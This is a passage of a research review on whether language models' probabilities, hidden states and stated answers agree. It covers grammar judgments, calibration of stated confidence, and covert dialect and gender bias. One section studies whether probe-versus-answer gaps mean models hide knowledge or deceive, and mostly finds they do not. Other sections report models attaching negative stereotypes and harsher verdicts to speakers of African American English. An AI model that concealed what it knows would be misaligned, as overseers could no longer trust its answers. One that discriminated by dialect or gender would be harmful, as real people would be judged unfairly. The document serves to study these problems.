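Chen and Jumelet describe post-training as damaging the model's grammar. However, they scored base models on bare text and tuned models inside a chat template, so the comparison changes both the training and the format. Context clearly affects the scores. When they put a short statement of its language, written in that language, before each sentence, average score accuracy rose by about 2 points in both base and tuned models. That is more than half the size of the drop they attribute to post-training. The drop may well be real, but a fair estimate needs both kinds of model scored in the same format.

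A small gap can also mean that a model is poor at the language. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the gap in tuned Gemma 3 fell from 22.8 points in the smallest model to 3.8 in the largest. In the 36 languages with the least text, the gap was 3.5 points in the smallest model and 4.7 in the largest, because the scores were not far above chance.

### Stress, where answers can do better

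Subject-verb agreement appears in almost every sentence a model reads or writes. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, studied a feature that models write much less often, the marking of the stressed word in a sentence. If someone asks "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good reply and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. The words are the same, and which version fits depends only on the context.

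Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 tuned models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 35 billion parameters. For the score, he compared the probabilities of the two sentences as chat replies. He also asked the models to choose between them, in both orders, or to judge one sentence at a time with yes or no.

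Every model's scores beat chance. In the smaller models, the scores were also more accurate than the answers, as in the earlier studies. But in the three largest Gemma 4 models, a forced choice between the sentences was much more accurate than the scores, and in Qwen3.5 27B it was somewhat more accurate. The highest accuracy was 95.3%, from Gemma 4 31B with one of the forced-choice prompts. Yes-or-no questions were generally less accurate than forced choice.

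Pasternak's explanation is that the models rarely mark stress unless something in the conversation prompts it. The scored replies are therefore unusual for a model to write, so their probabilities are a less reliable guide. In the forced choice, the question includes both marked sentences, so it doesn't matter how unlikely the model would be to produce them, and the model can compare them directly.

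The explanation must also assume that stress marking makes the scores noisier, so that they carry less information about where the stress belongs. Both sentences in a pair contain the marking, so if it only made every sentence a thousand times less probable, the difference between their log probabilities would not change.

To test the idea, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". If unusual output is the problem, this should hurt the scores more than the forced choices, and it did. Across the 17 models and two forced-choice prompts, forced choice significantly beat the scores in five cases with ordinary markers and in twelve with random symbols. A regression that accounted for the scores starting higher in many models gave the same result.

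The wide margins in Gemma 4 may also be partly due to tuned Gemma 4 generally having poor sentence scores in a chat format. Chen and Jumelet used ordinary sentences without stress marking and found by far the largest loss of score accuracy after post-training in this family. Pasternak tested no base models, so his results can't separate this from the effect of unusual markers. The random-symbol experiment does support his account more broadly, since nearly all the models showed the larger drop in scores.

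### Dice, coins and diagnoses

Mondal and colleagues looked for a similar disagreement about chance. They gave ten tuned models, with 14 to 235 billion parameters, more than a thousand short scenarios, each written both as a multiple-choice question and as an unfinished text that stopped just before the result. For example, one question introduced two fair coins and asked for the probability of getting no heads, with five fractions to choose from. The unfinished version ended with "The coins are flipped and the resulting number of Heads is equal to", and the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the possible next words.

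With two fair coins, the chance of exactly one head is 1/2, and the chances of no heads and two heads are 1/4 each. A completion counted as correct if the model gave the highest probability to the most likely result, in this case "1".

In this simple form, the models mostly answered the questions and completed the text correctly. When the text also mentioned the result of an earlier flip, most models still answered the questions well, but their completions became much less accurate. Some of the dice texts included a clue, such as that the result was even. Every model completed the text correctly when the clues left only one possible result, but when several remained, the models often favored an unlikely one, even though they could usually answer the corresponding question.

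Mentioning an earlier result also changed the probabilities when it should have made no difference. Llama-3.3-70B gave the six faces of a fair die almost equal probabilities, but when the text mentioned a first roll, its probabilities for the second became uneven, with the number already rolled too likely or too unlikely. When a text described six options, A to F, as equally likely, the ten models gave A a probability between 0.24 and 0.79 instead of 0.17. Models show a related weakness when users ask them to draw repeatedly from a distribution.

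These results show that knowing a probability and writing text that follows it are separate abilities. A mismatch between the two isn't always a contradiction. A model that completes every story about a fair die with "3" writes nothing false in any one story, since the die can land on 3, and the fault appears only across many stories. But a single completion can be wrong when it states which result is most likely, as in the medical scenarios.

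### The case of Sam

The most striking example that Mondal and colleagues offer is the one about Sam, the hospital employee whose ward the text leaves open. Llama-3.3-70B received the figures in the first two columns, and the last column follows from them:

| Condition | Surgical wards (18% of staff) | Other wards (82% of staff) | All staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Burnout | 8% | 16% | 14.56% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 10% | 10.54% |
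| Depression | 7% | 5% | 5.36% |

For burnout, for instance, the calculation is 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.56%, which makes it the most likely of the three.

In the multiple-choice version, the model was almost certain of the correct option, which put the probability of anxiety at 11%. In the open-ended version, the researchers supplied the start of the assistant's reply: "Based on this data, I conclude that Sam is most likely to suffer from". The model then gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%, and burnout and depression less than 1% together.

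Only the second prompt requires comparing all three conditions. Someone could correctly say that Sam has an 11% chance of anxiety without working out the chance of burnout. So although the model appears to have the right answer and write the wrong one, it may not have worked out the right answer at all.

The multiple-choice question was also easier than it looks. The overall rate of anxiety has to lie between the rates for the two groups, 10% and 13%. Of the options (11%, 10%, 63%, 13% and 72%), only 11% does, so the model could have picked it without weighting the two rates by group size.

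Because the sentence says "most likely", an ideal model would put nearly all its probability on "burnout", since Sam's chance of burnout is about 15% and his chance of anxiety is about 11%. The model's mistake is choosing anxiety, not giving one word a high probability. Mondal and colleagues compare the 99.08% with these true figures, but it should not be read as a wildly inflated estimate of Sam's chance of anxiety.

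The researchers also discarded some probability by comparing only the expected words. The loss was small for most models and scenarios, and with dice it never averaged above 0.02. It was largest for Mistral-Small-24B in the medical scenarios, averaging 0.249, because the model tended to start with the asterisks that produce bold type. Losing a quarter of the probability could change which condition leads in a close case. It can't explain Sam's case, because Llama lost only 0.003 on average in the medical scenarios and "anxiety" led by about 98 points.

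The model still made a plain error, because it repeated that anxiety was the most likely condition even after its own calculation had ranked burnout as most likely. The supplied opening forced it to name a condition before calculating, so the example doesn't show what it would have concluded if it had calculated first.

Both of Sam's results also come from an assistant's reply in a chat, one of them with the first words supplied. They are more like two answers that don't fit together well than a score and an answer. A more direct test would be to ask the model "Which condition is Sam most likely to have?", with burnout, anxiety and depression as the options, and then have it complete the unfinished sentence. If the model chose burnout when asked but wrote "anxiety" in the sentence, the disagreement would be hard to explain away.

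## Do stated facts and stated confidence match the signals inside the model?

A factual question usually has one right answer, so researchers can check a model's reply, token probabilities and hidden states against it. They can also ask the model how confident it is and compare its stated confidence with the probability it assigned to its answer. Both comparisons often reveal disagreements, which researchers have interpreted in very different ways.

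### Probes against answers

By 2023, several groups had found that probes could tell true statements from false ones more accurately than the models' own answers did. Some researchers concluded that the models were lying. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at the individual questions behind the averages. For each question, they compared the probability that the model gave the right answer when asked with the probability that a probe gave it. They sorted the disagreements into three classes:

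- Confabulation means that one of the two is uncertain, either the model or the probe.
- Deception means that the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. The label describes only this pattern, whatever its cause.
- Heterogeneity means that the probe and the model have different strengths, so each does better on some of the questions.

Confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for far more of the disagreements than deception did, which suggests that the models were not generally hiding what they knew. On a plot of all the questions, the disagreements were roughly symmetrical, with no notable cluster where the probe was sure of the truth and the model was sure of a falsehood.

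Probes were more accurate on average. In a talk about *Cognitive Dissonance*, its co-author Stephen Casper gave the example of a model that is right about 70% of the time and a probe that is right about 75% of the time, and attributed most of the difference to calibration. Researchers train a probe on many labelled examples from the task, while the model answers without having seen any.

An invented example shows how this can affect accuracy. Suppose a model is unsure about 20 statements, half of them true. It gives the answer "true" a probability of 0.60 for each true statement and 0.52 for each false one. Its more probable answer is always "true", so it gets only ten right. A probe trained on labelled examples could learn to set the threshold at 0.56 and get all 20 right, even though the model's probabilities already separated the two groups. Yan and colleagues used the same kind of information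 when they corrected answers to logic problems by adding a constant to each answer's score.

When Liu and colleagues trained the model itself on examples from the task, its answers became more accurate than the probe's. Combining a probe with the model's answers could also improve on either alone, which makes sense if they fail on different questions. So if a trained probe is more accurate than a model that wasn't trained on the task, that is poor evidence that the model has hidden knowledge.

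Error probes also transfer badly between tasks. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) read the hidden states at the exact words of the answer and detected errors better than existing methods did. But a detector trained on one kind of task worked only on tasks that needed similar skills, so the researchers doubt that models have a universal signal for truth.

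### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

A model's hidden states may reflect that an answer is doubtful without containing the right one. For this reason, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, they took every pair made up of one right and one wrong answer and calculated

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

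K depends on the method that produces the scores. The researchers say a model has "hidden knowledge" if a probe gives a higher average K than any score based on token probabilities.

They tested this on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the true answer if it was missing. A second language model marked each answer right or wrong. The probe's training questions shared no people, companies or works with the test questions, so the probe could not have learned the test answers during training.

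One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are some of the scores from Gemma-2-9B:

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked about it | Probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
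| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked the six answers perfectly, which counts as full knowledge under this definition. But it gave each one a probability below 0.5, so it would have rejected them all if researchers had used it to judge each answer separately with the usual cutoff.

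Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on token probabilities. This figure is relative, so if token probabilities ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and only 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

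On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model can know an answer perfectly and practically never write it. But on those questions, the true answer was also the only candidate not taken from the model's own samples. A probe that merely favored answers the model would not write could have produced the same ranking. Adding plausible wrong answers that the model had never written would test this explanation.

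The knowledge is useful only if the model produces the correct answer. Across the three models, greedy decoding got 21.2% of questions right, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers also added the correct answers that the models had failed to produce to the samples, accuracy reached 32.0%.

Gekhman and colleagues count all token probabilities as "external", because anyone with access to the model's outputs can observe them. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the probabilities of answer tokens as "internal" and compares them with the confidence a model reports. Both choices are reasonable, but a claim that a model knows more internally than it expresses can refer to different comparisons in different papers.

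Gekhman and colleagues' external scores also include both sides of the gap between probability scores and stated answers. One score is the probability that the model writes a given answer, and another is the probability that it responds "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. Asking worked better for every model and type of question. So what the models tended to write differed from what they accepted when asked, and both differed from the probe's results.

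### Retrieving facts and recognizing them

Later work suggests that retrieval is often the main problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and estimated that the strongest had encoded over 95% of them. The models failed most often on rare facts and on reversed questions, which ask for a fact in the opposite direction from the training text.

Reasoning before answering can help models recall facts. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared models with reasoning turned on and off, drawing up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning, every model tested was more likely to produce the right answer at least once, and less capable models benefited more. Gekhman and colleagues sampled short, direct answers, so some of the facts that never appeared in their 1,000 samples might have appeared if the model had reasoned first.

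A probe may detect how hard a question is rather than what the model knows. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared how well probes on a model's own hidden states and probes on another model's hidden states predicted whether the first model's answer would be correct. On the full data sets, the model's own hidden states gave no advantage, since similar models tend to get the same questions right. On questions where the models differed, the model's own hidden states did about 5% better for facts. This is more evidence of information specific to the model than Song and colleagues found for grammar, but it doesn't show that the model can report that information.

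### Two measures of confidence

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers usually summarize departures from this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and calculate

ECE = Σ (nᵦ / N) · |accuracyᵦ − average confidenceᵦ|

where nᵦ is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

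Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It reports 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 40, of which 22 are right. Accuracy is 70% in the first bin and 55% in the second, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.20 and 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

A low ECE doesn't make a confidence score useful for spotting errors. The model in this example is right 64% of the time, so if it reported 64% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two, as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant 64% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, while the original scores reach about 0.58 despite their worse calibration.

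### How closely do stated confidence and token probabilities agree?

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. They compared this rating with the probability of the chosen option, after rescaling the options' probabilities to add up to one. On two tasks with free-form answers, they drew five responses and measured how much the responses varied in meaning.

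On the classification tasks, the average correlation between the two signals across individual questions was 0.135, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The correlation rises to 0.48 when each task, model and prompt contributes only its average confidence, mostly because tuned models tend to have higher values than base models for both signals. Within base models the correlation of the averages was 0.26, and within tuned models it was practically zero.

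For individual questions, the comparison between base and tuned models came out as follows:

| Measure | Base models | Tuned models | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correlation between the two signals | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| Distance between the two signals | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 | < 0.001 |

The slightly higher correlation in tuned models is not statistically significant. The increases in distance and calibration error are significant, and the increase in calibration error is much clearer. The first two rows compare the model's signals with each other, while the third compares its stated confidence with the truth, so one row can improve without another improving.

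The researchers also prompted the two groups differently. They gave base models two solved examples with middling confidence scores, such as 5 and 6, and gave tuned models format instructions, sometimes with a sample score of 2. Zhang and colleagues' own tests showed that example scores change the scores a model reports, so the difference in calibration may not come entirely from tuning.

One reason for the weak correlations is that models use little of the rating scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when asked only for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. If nearly every answer gets a near-maximum rating, the ratings can't reflect differences between questions. In larger tuned models, the token probabilities also tend to cluster near 1. Zhang and colleagues found higher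 correlations where the ratings were more spread out, but those ratings were also further from the probabilities.

Rewording the prompt did little to make stated confidence match token probabilities. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant remarks before the question raised stated confidence and lowered its correlation with token probabilities. Asking the models to report the probabilities in their final layer did not significantly improve the correlation.

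Even so, stated confidence can be somewhat useful. In a small test with GPT-4.1-nano, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question and took the majority answer, which gave 73.1% accuracy. Weighting each vote by the model's confidence score raised accuracy to 78.3%.

### Why studies disagree about the better signal

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback was better calibrated than their conditional probabilities. Early reports that preference training harmed the calibration of token probabilities fit this finding, but they concern models that developers have long since replaced. Later studies reached different conclusions, and some favored token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that researchers can get either result from the same model and answers.

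Researchers asked five tuned models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept the answers, stated confidence and grading fixed, and measured the probability of each answer's words in different contexts, including after the bare question and after the full original prompt. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The difference probably arises because tuned models often open their replies with words other than the answer, which also distorts first-token scores.

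The change of context also affected how well the probabilities ranked the answers. Their average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence averaged 0.702, so it looks better than the probabilities in the first comparison and worse in the second. The difference in ECE between the two signals changed by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as its original average size of 0.304. A different signal came out better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and data set. Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, and less came from the added request for confidence.

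The context in which a model wrote an answer seems fairer for judging its confidence in that answer, and token probabilities usually rank answers better there. But they aren't well calibrated there, since their average was higher than the model's accuracy in all 20 combinations.

Researchers also calculate token confidence in different ways. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared two of these ways, using either the raw probability of the chosen answer's label or that label's share of the total probability of all valid labels. Across 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, the choice between them changed the ECE by 0.149 on average. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on a test of sentiment in film reviews, where the ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the share.

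Test difficulty also matters. A model that always reports 90% confidence will have an ECE of 0.05 on a test where it is right 85% of the time and 0.65 on one where it is right 25% of the time. Karmakar and Chatterjee found something like this in five tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points and was much worse calibrated than token probabilities. On four easier tests, the difference between the two signals was usually small, and stated confidence was often better calibrated.

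These figures leave out replies that contain no readable confidence score. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable score in only 0.2% of its replies to the sentiment test. Studies that average over all prompts can hide such failures or drop the affected replies without saying so.

Findings on the effect of tuning also vary between studies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of three models on three multiple-choice tests. Tuning made token probabilities less well calibrated in all nine comparisons. It improved the calibration of stated confidence in six and worsened it in three, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that tuned models' stated confidence was less well calibrated on average.

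Two of Proskurina and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B show how tuning can have opposite effects:

| | ARC-Easy, base | ARC-Easy, tuned | MMLU, base | MMLU, tuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 82.2% | 82.2% | 64.1% | 68.4% |
| Average stated confidence | 49.2% | 90.4% | 48.2% | 91.8% |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.330 | 0.085 | 0.166 | 0.237 |

Stated confidence rose by more than 40 points on both tests. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, this brought it closer to the model's accuracy. On MMLU, it started well below the model's accuracy and ended even further above it. So the smaller gap on ARC-Easy doesn't mean the model got better at judging its answers.

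The two studies' results differ more for base models than for tuned ones. Averaged over the nine comparisons, Proskurina and colleagues' ECE for stated confidence is 0.312 for base models and 0.247 for tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues' averages are 0.191 and 0.287. A base model isn't trained to rate its own answers, so its stated confidence probably depends a lot on the prompt. The studies also used different tests, and neither can separate the effects of preference training from those of the other post-training stages.

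### What does stated confidence measure?

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemma 3 27B mostly does not work out its stated confidence from its token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break just after the answer explained 38%.

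To test whether the model uses this hidden state, the researchers replaced it with one from another question. The model's stated confidence fell when the replacement came from a question on which the model had low confidence and rose when it came from a high-confidence question, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Changing the hidden state that produces the answer's first token made no difference. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer after writing it, before anyone asks about confidence, and to use that evaluation when asked.

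That evaluation may be partly about something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence rating. He later showed them their answers and let them either keep each one or change it to "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.13 for verbal ratings and 0.20 for numeric ratings, but only 0.018 for token probabilities. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern in their stated confidence.

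The difference in AUROC could arise simply because the model withdraws every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold. Its confidence would then predict withdrawals very well, even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. What remained was clearly not random, because it still predicted the model's choice, but it was barely better than chance at predicting correctness. That weak result is partly due to the method, since token probabilities carried most of the information about correctness.

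Experiments on hidden states also suggest that models represent stated confidence separately from accuracy and token probabilities. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes could predict both the model's accuracy and its stated confidence, but used directions almost at right angles to each other. A change in the hidden state that raises stated confidence can therefore leave the accuracy signal nearly unchanged. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran found a direction linked to stated confidence but not to token probabilities, and shifting the hidden states along it changed how often the model withdrew its answers.

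A model's wording can also understate its confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared how decisively reasoning models worded their answers with several estimates of their underlying confidence. By two of these estimates, the wording was too cautious more often than it was too decisive.

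## Do models deny prejudices and political leanings that their probabilities show?

Prejudice is harder to check than stated confidence, which researchers can compare with the share of a model's answers that are right. Tuned models usually reject a racist or sexist statement when a user asks about it directly, but that doesn't show they treat people equally in other tasks. Researchers have therefore built indirect tests, only some of which use probabilities. Instead of asking about race or gender, these tests use a dialect, a name or a choice between two people.

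### The same content in two dialects

Sociolinguists study prejudice against dialects with the matched guise technique, in which people hear recordings of two dialects and judge the speakers' character. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the technique to language models under the name matched guise probing. The paper uses tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and in Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version begins "I am so happy". The two versions mean the same thing, and the prompt never mentions race.

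The researchers placed each tweet in a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and looked up the probability of an adjective as the next word. For n pairs of tweets, the association between an adjective x and African American English is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | tweet i in African American English) / P(x | tweet i in Standardized American English)]

A positive score means the adjective tends to be more probable after the African American English version. For example, if a model gives "intelligent" a probability of 0.004 after the standard version of a tweet and 0.002 after the African American English version, the log ratio for that pair is ln(0.5) = −0.69. The formula compares the same word in both contexts, so the word's general frequency cancels out, much as the message cancels out in a grammatical minimal pair.

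The main set contained 2,019 tweets with their translations. A second set used unrelated tweets in the two dialects. This gives less control but is more realistic, because people who speak differently also tend to write about different things. The two sets gave similar results, so the published figures combine them. The study covered 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), all of which developers have long since replaced. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were trained on human feedback.

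### Naming the group

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that asked Americans to pick from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. The series began in 1933, and other researchers repeated the exercise in 2012. Hofmann and colleagues also tested what the models associated with African Americans when a prompt named the group. They replaced the tweets with descriptions of people as Black or white and kept the rest of the method. They call stereotypes "covert" when dialect evokes them and "overt" when naming the group does.

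The five adjectives that GPT-4 associated most with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named the group, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

The researchers also measured how highly each model ranked the adjectives that people had chosen in each study. Random rankings score 0.162 on average. GPT-3.5's covert stereotypes scored 0.466 against the 1933 study and 0.230 against the 2012 one, while its overt stereotypes scored 0.118 and 0.233. Only the 0.466 score is significantly above chance. So the dialect alone brought out associations that resemble those recorded in 1933, while naming the group did not.

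The study measures a disagreement between the models' probabilities in two contexts, one that names a race and one that only hints at it. The researchers didn't ask the models for their opinion of African Americans and read the written replies, so the study doesn't directly measure the gap between probabilities and stated answers. The result still matters for stated answers, because any direct question about prejudice has to name the group.

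The two contexts might also concern different things, since a model could associate nonstandard spelling with carelessness, whoever the writer is. To test this, the researchers tried other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random noise. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against deviations from the standard could adequately explain the results. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for the immediate future, were enough to evoke the stereotypes.

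### Jobs and verdicts

The same formula, applied to 84 occupations, gives an average score of −0.046, which means the models associated the occupations slightly less with African American English than with standard American English. The occupations with the weakest association with African American English included psychologist, professor and economist, and those with the strongest included cook, soldier and guard. Across all models, occupations with a stronger association tended to have lower prestige, and this relationship accounted for 19% of the variation. For GPT-3.5 alone, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant, partly because this model linked the dialect so strongly to music and entertainment.

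The researchers also described a trial in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted", corrected for how likely each word was without any tweet, and counted the higher one as the verdict. The verdict was "convicted" for 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard American English. In a second experiment, where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, a death sentence scored higher than a life sentence for 27.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of the others.

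The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so any difference between dialects is unjustified. But comparing two words leaves out everything else a model might have written, including a refusal to judge someone on one tweet. The percentages show how dialect shifts the balance between two verdicts, not how often a chatbot would give either one.

### With and without human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5 on two measures. Stereotype strength is the average association score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average for all other adjectives. Favorability is the average rating of the model's top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2, weighted by how strong each association is.

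| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strength, overt | 0.135 | −0.119 | < 0.05 |
| Strength, covert | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.3 |
| Favorability, overt | −0.221 | 1.047 | < 0.001 |
| Favorability, covert | −1.146 | −1.029 | 0.6 |

(The journal version prints GPT-3's overt favorability without the minus sign. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), has −0.221, which fits the test statistic that both versions report.)

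The gap between overt and covert favorability grew from 0.93 to 2.08. Nearly all of the change came from a rise in overt favorability, as words like "brilliant" and "imaginative" replaced "aggressive", "loud" and "lazy".

The researchers conclude that feedback training hides racism on the surface but leaves it in place underneath. The figures fit that description, but they would also fit if training had changed the model's behavior only in the kind of prompt it covered. The researchers note that common feedback data sets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. The evidence that covert racism didn't change is also thin, because each average comes from nine prompts. GPT-3.5 was also a later model that differed from GPT-3 in more than its feedback training, so other changes may have contributed.

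Tuned models don't always keep their indirect biases, either. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favored their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the tuned models did.

### Models that pass the direct tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 for bias directly by asking it questions about people without giving enough information to answer them. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then gave two indirect tests to eight tuned models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three Llama 2 chat models. Both tests use what the models write, not their token probabilities, so the study compares one kind of stated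 answer with another.

The word association test adapts a psychological test that times how quickly people sort words into groups. The model gets a list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and writes one label after each word. The score is

bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the female stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit the male stereotype) − 1

A score of 0 means no overall pattern, and 1 means a perfect stereotype. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science and mathematics, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another reply, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1. When scores were averaged over the models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes in the study appeared, and larger models tended to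 show more bias.

It isn't clear what such a list reveals. The instructions offer no neutral label, and "marvelous" has no correct color. A model following them may use the stereotype only because no other pattern is available. Bai and colleagues themselves don't want a model with no such associations, since it might be unable to recognize stereotypes.

The decision test is harder to explain away. The model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them to two roles. For example, it describes Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. The biases were weaker than in the word lists, but again 19 of the 21 stereotypes had a significant effect.

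The format contributed to this result too. GPT-4 was less biased when the researchers asked it about one person at a time. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time. If two students have to take different subjects, even a small difference like this can decide who gets which, and so produce a consistent pattern.

GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. Each one-point increase in its association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But the researchers put both tasks into one prompt, so GPT-4's word list was in the context when it made its decision, which may have strengthened the link.

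*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) later reported the same basic pattern, in which models showed no bias when asked explicitly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender" in word lists. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the word association test with stereotypes from the original study and found that reasoning before answering lowered the bias in some cases but not in others.

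### A vendor's audit of newer models

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven newer models on stereotypes about caste, gender, race and six other topics. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security services. They conclude that models go against stereotypes when a test is explicit and reproduce them when it is implicit, but their results support this for some models and contradict it for others.

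The study's stereotype score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice. The results for two of the models were:

| Task | Type | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Choose a person for a role or resource | Explicit | 0.910 | 1.000 |
| Judge which of two sentences is more plausible | Explicit | 0.156 | 0.696 |
| Complete a sentence about a person | Implicit | 0.871 | 0.574 |
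| Fill in a blank with a group | Implicit | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| Choose how a story continues | Implicit | 0.149 | 0.245 |
| Assign two people to roles | Implicit | 0.483 | 0.070 |
| Average, explicit | | 0.533 | 0.848 |
| Average, implicit | | 0.623 | 0.471 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the summary modestly, but GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers present as the sharpest example of their pattern, does the opposite. It made the stereotypical choice on every explicit decision prompt, while its sentence completions were much closer to neutral. In four of the seven models, the explicit average was higher than the implicit one.

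The researchers' explanation is that the models avoid explicit bias by refusing. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9% of the decision prompts but only 1.6% of the sentence completions, and the score excludes refusals. But refusals alone don't make the summary correct. Only 1,227 of GPT-5.4-mini's 2,478 decision prompts produced an answer that counted towards its score. If every other prompt counted as free of stereotypes, the model would have made a stereotypical choice on about 50% of the decision prompts and 56% of the sentence completions. It would then look slightly less biased on the explicit test, but only because missing answers would count as fair ones. GPT-OSS-120B's maximum score of 1.000 on decisions is based on only 136 answers.

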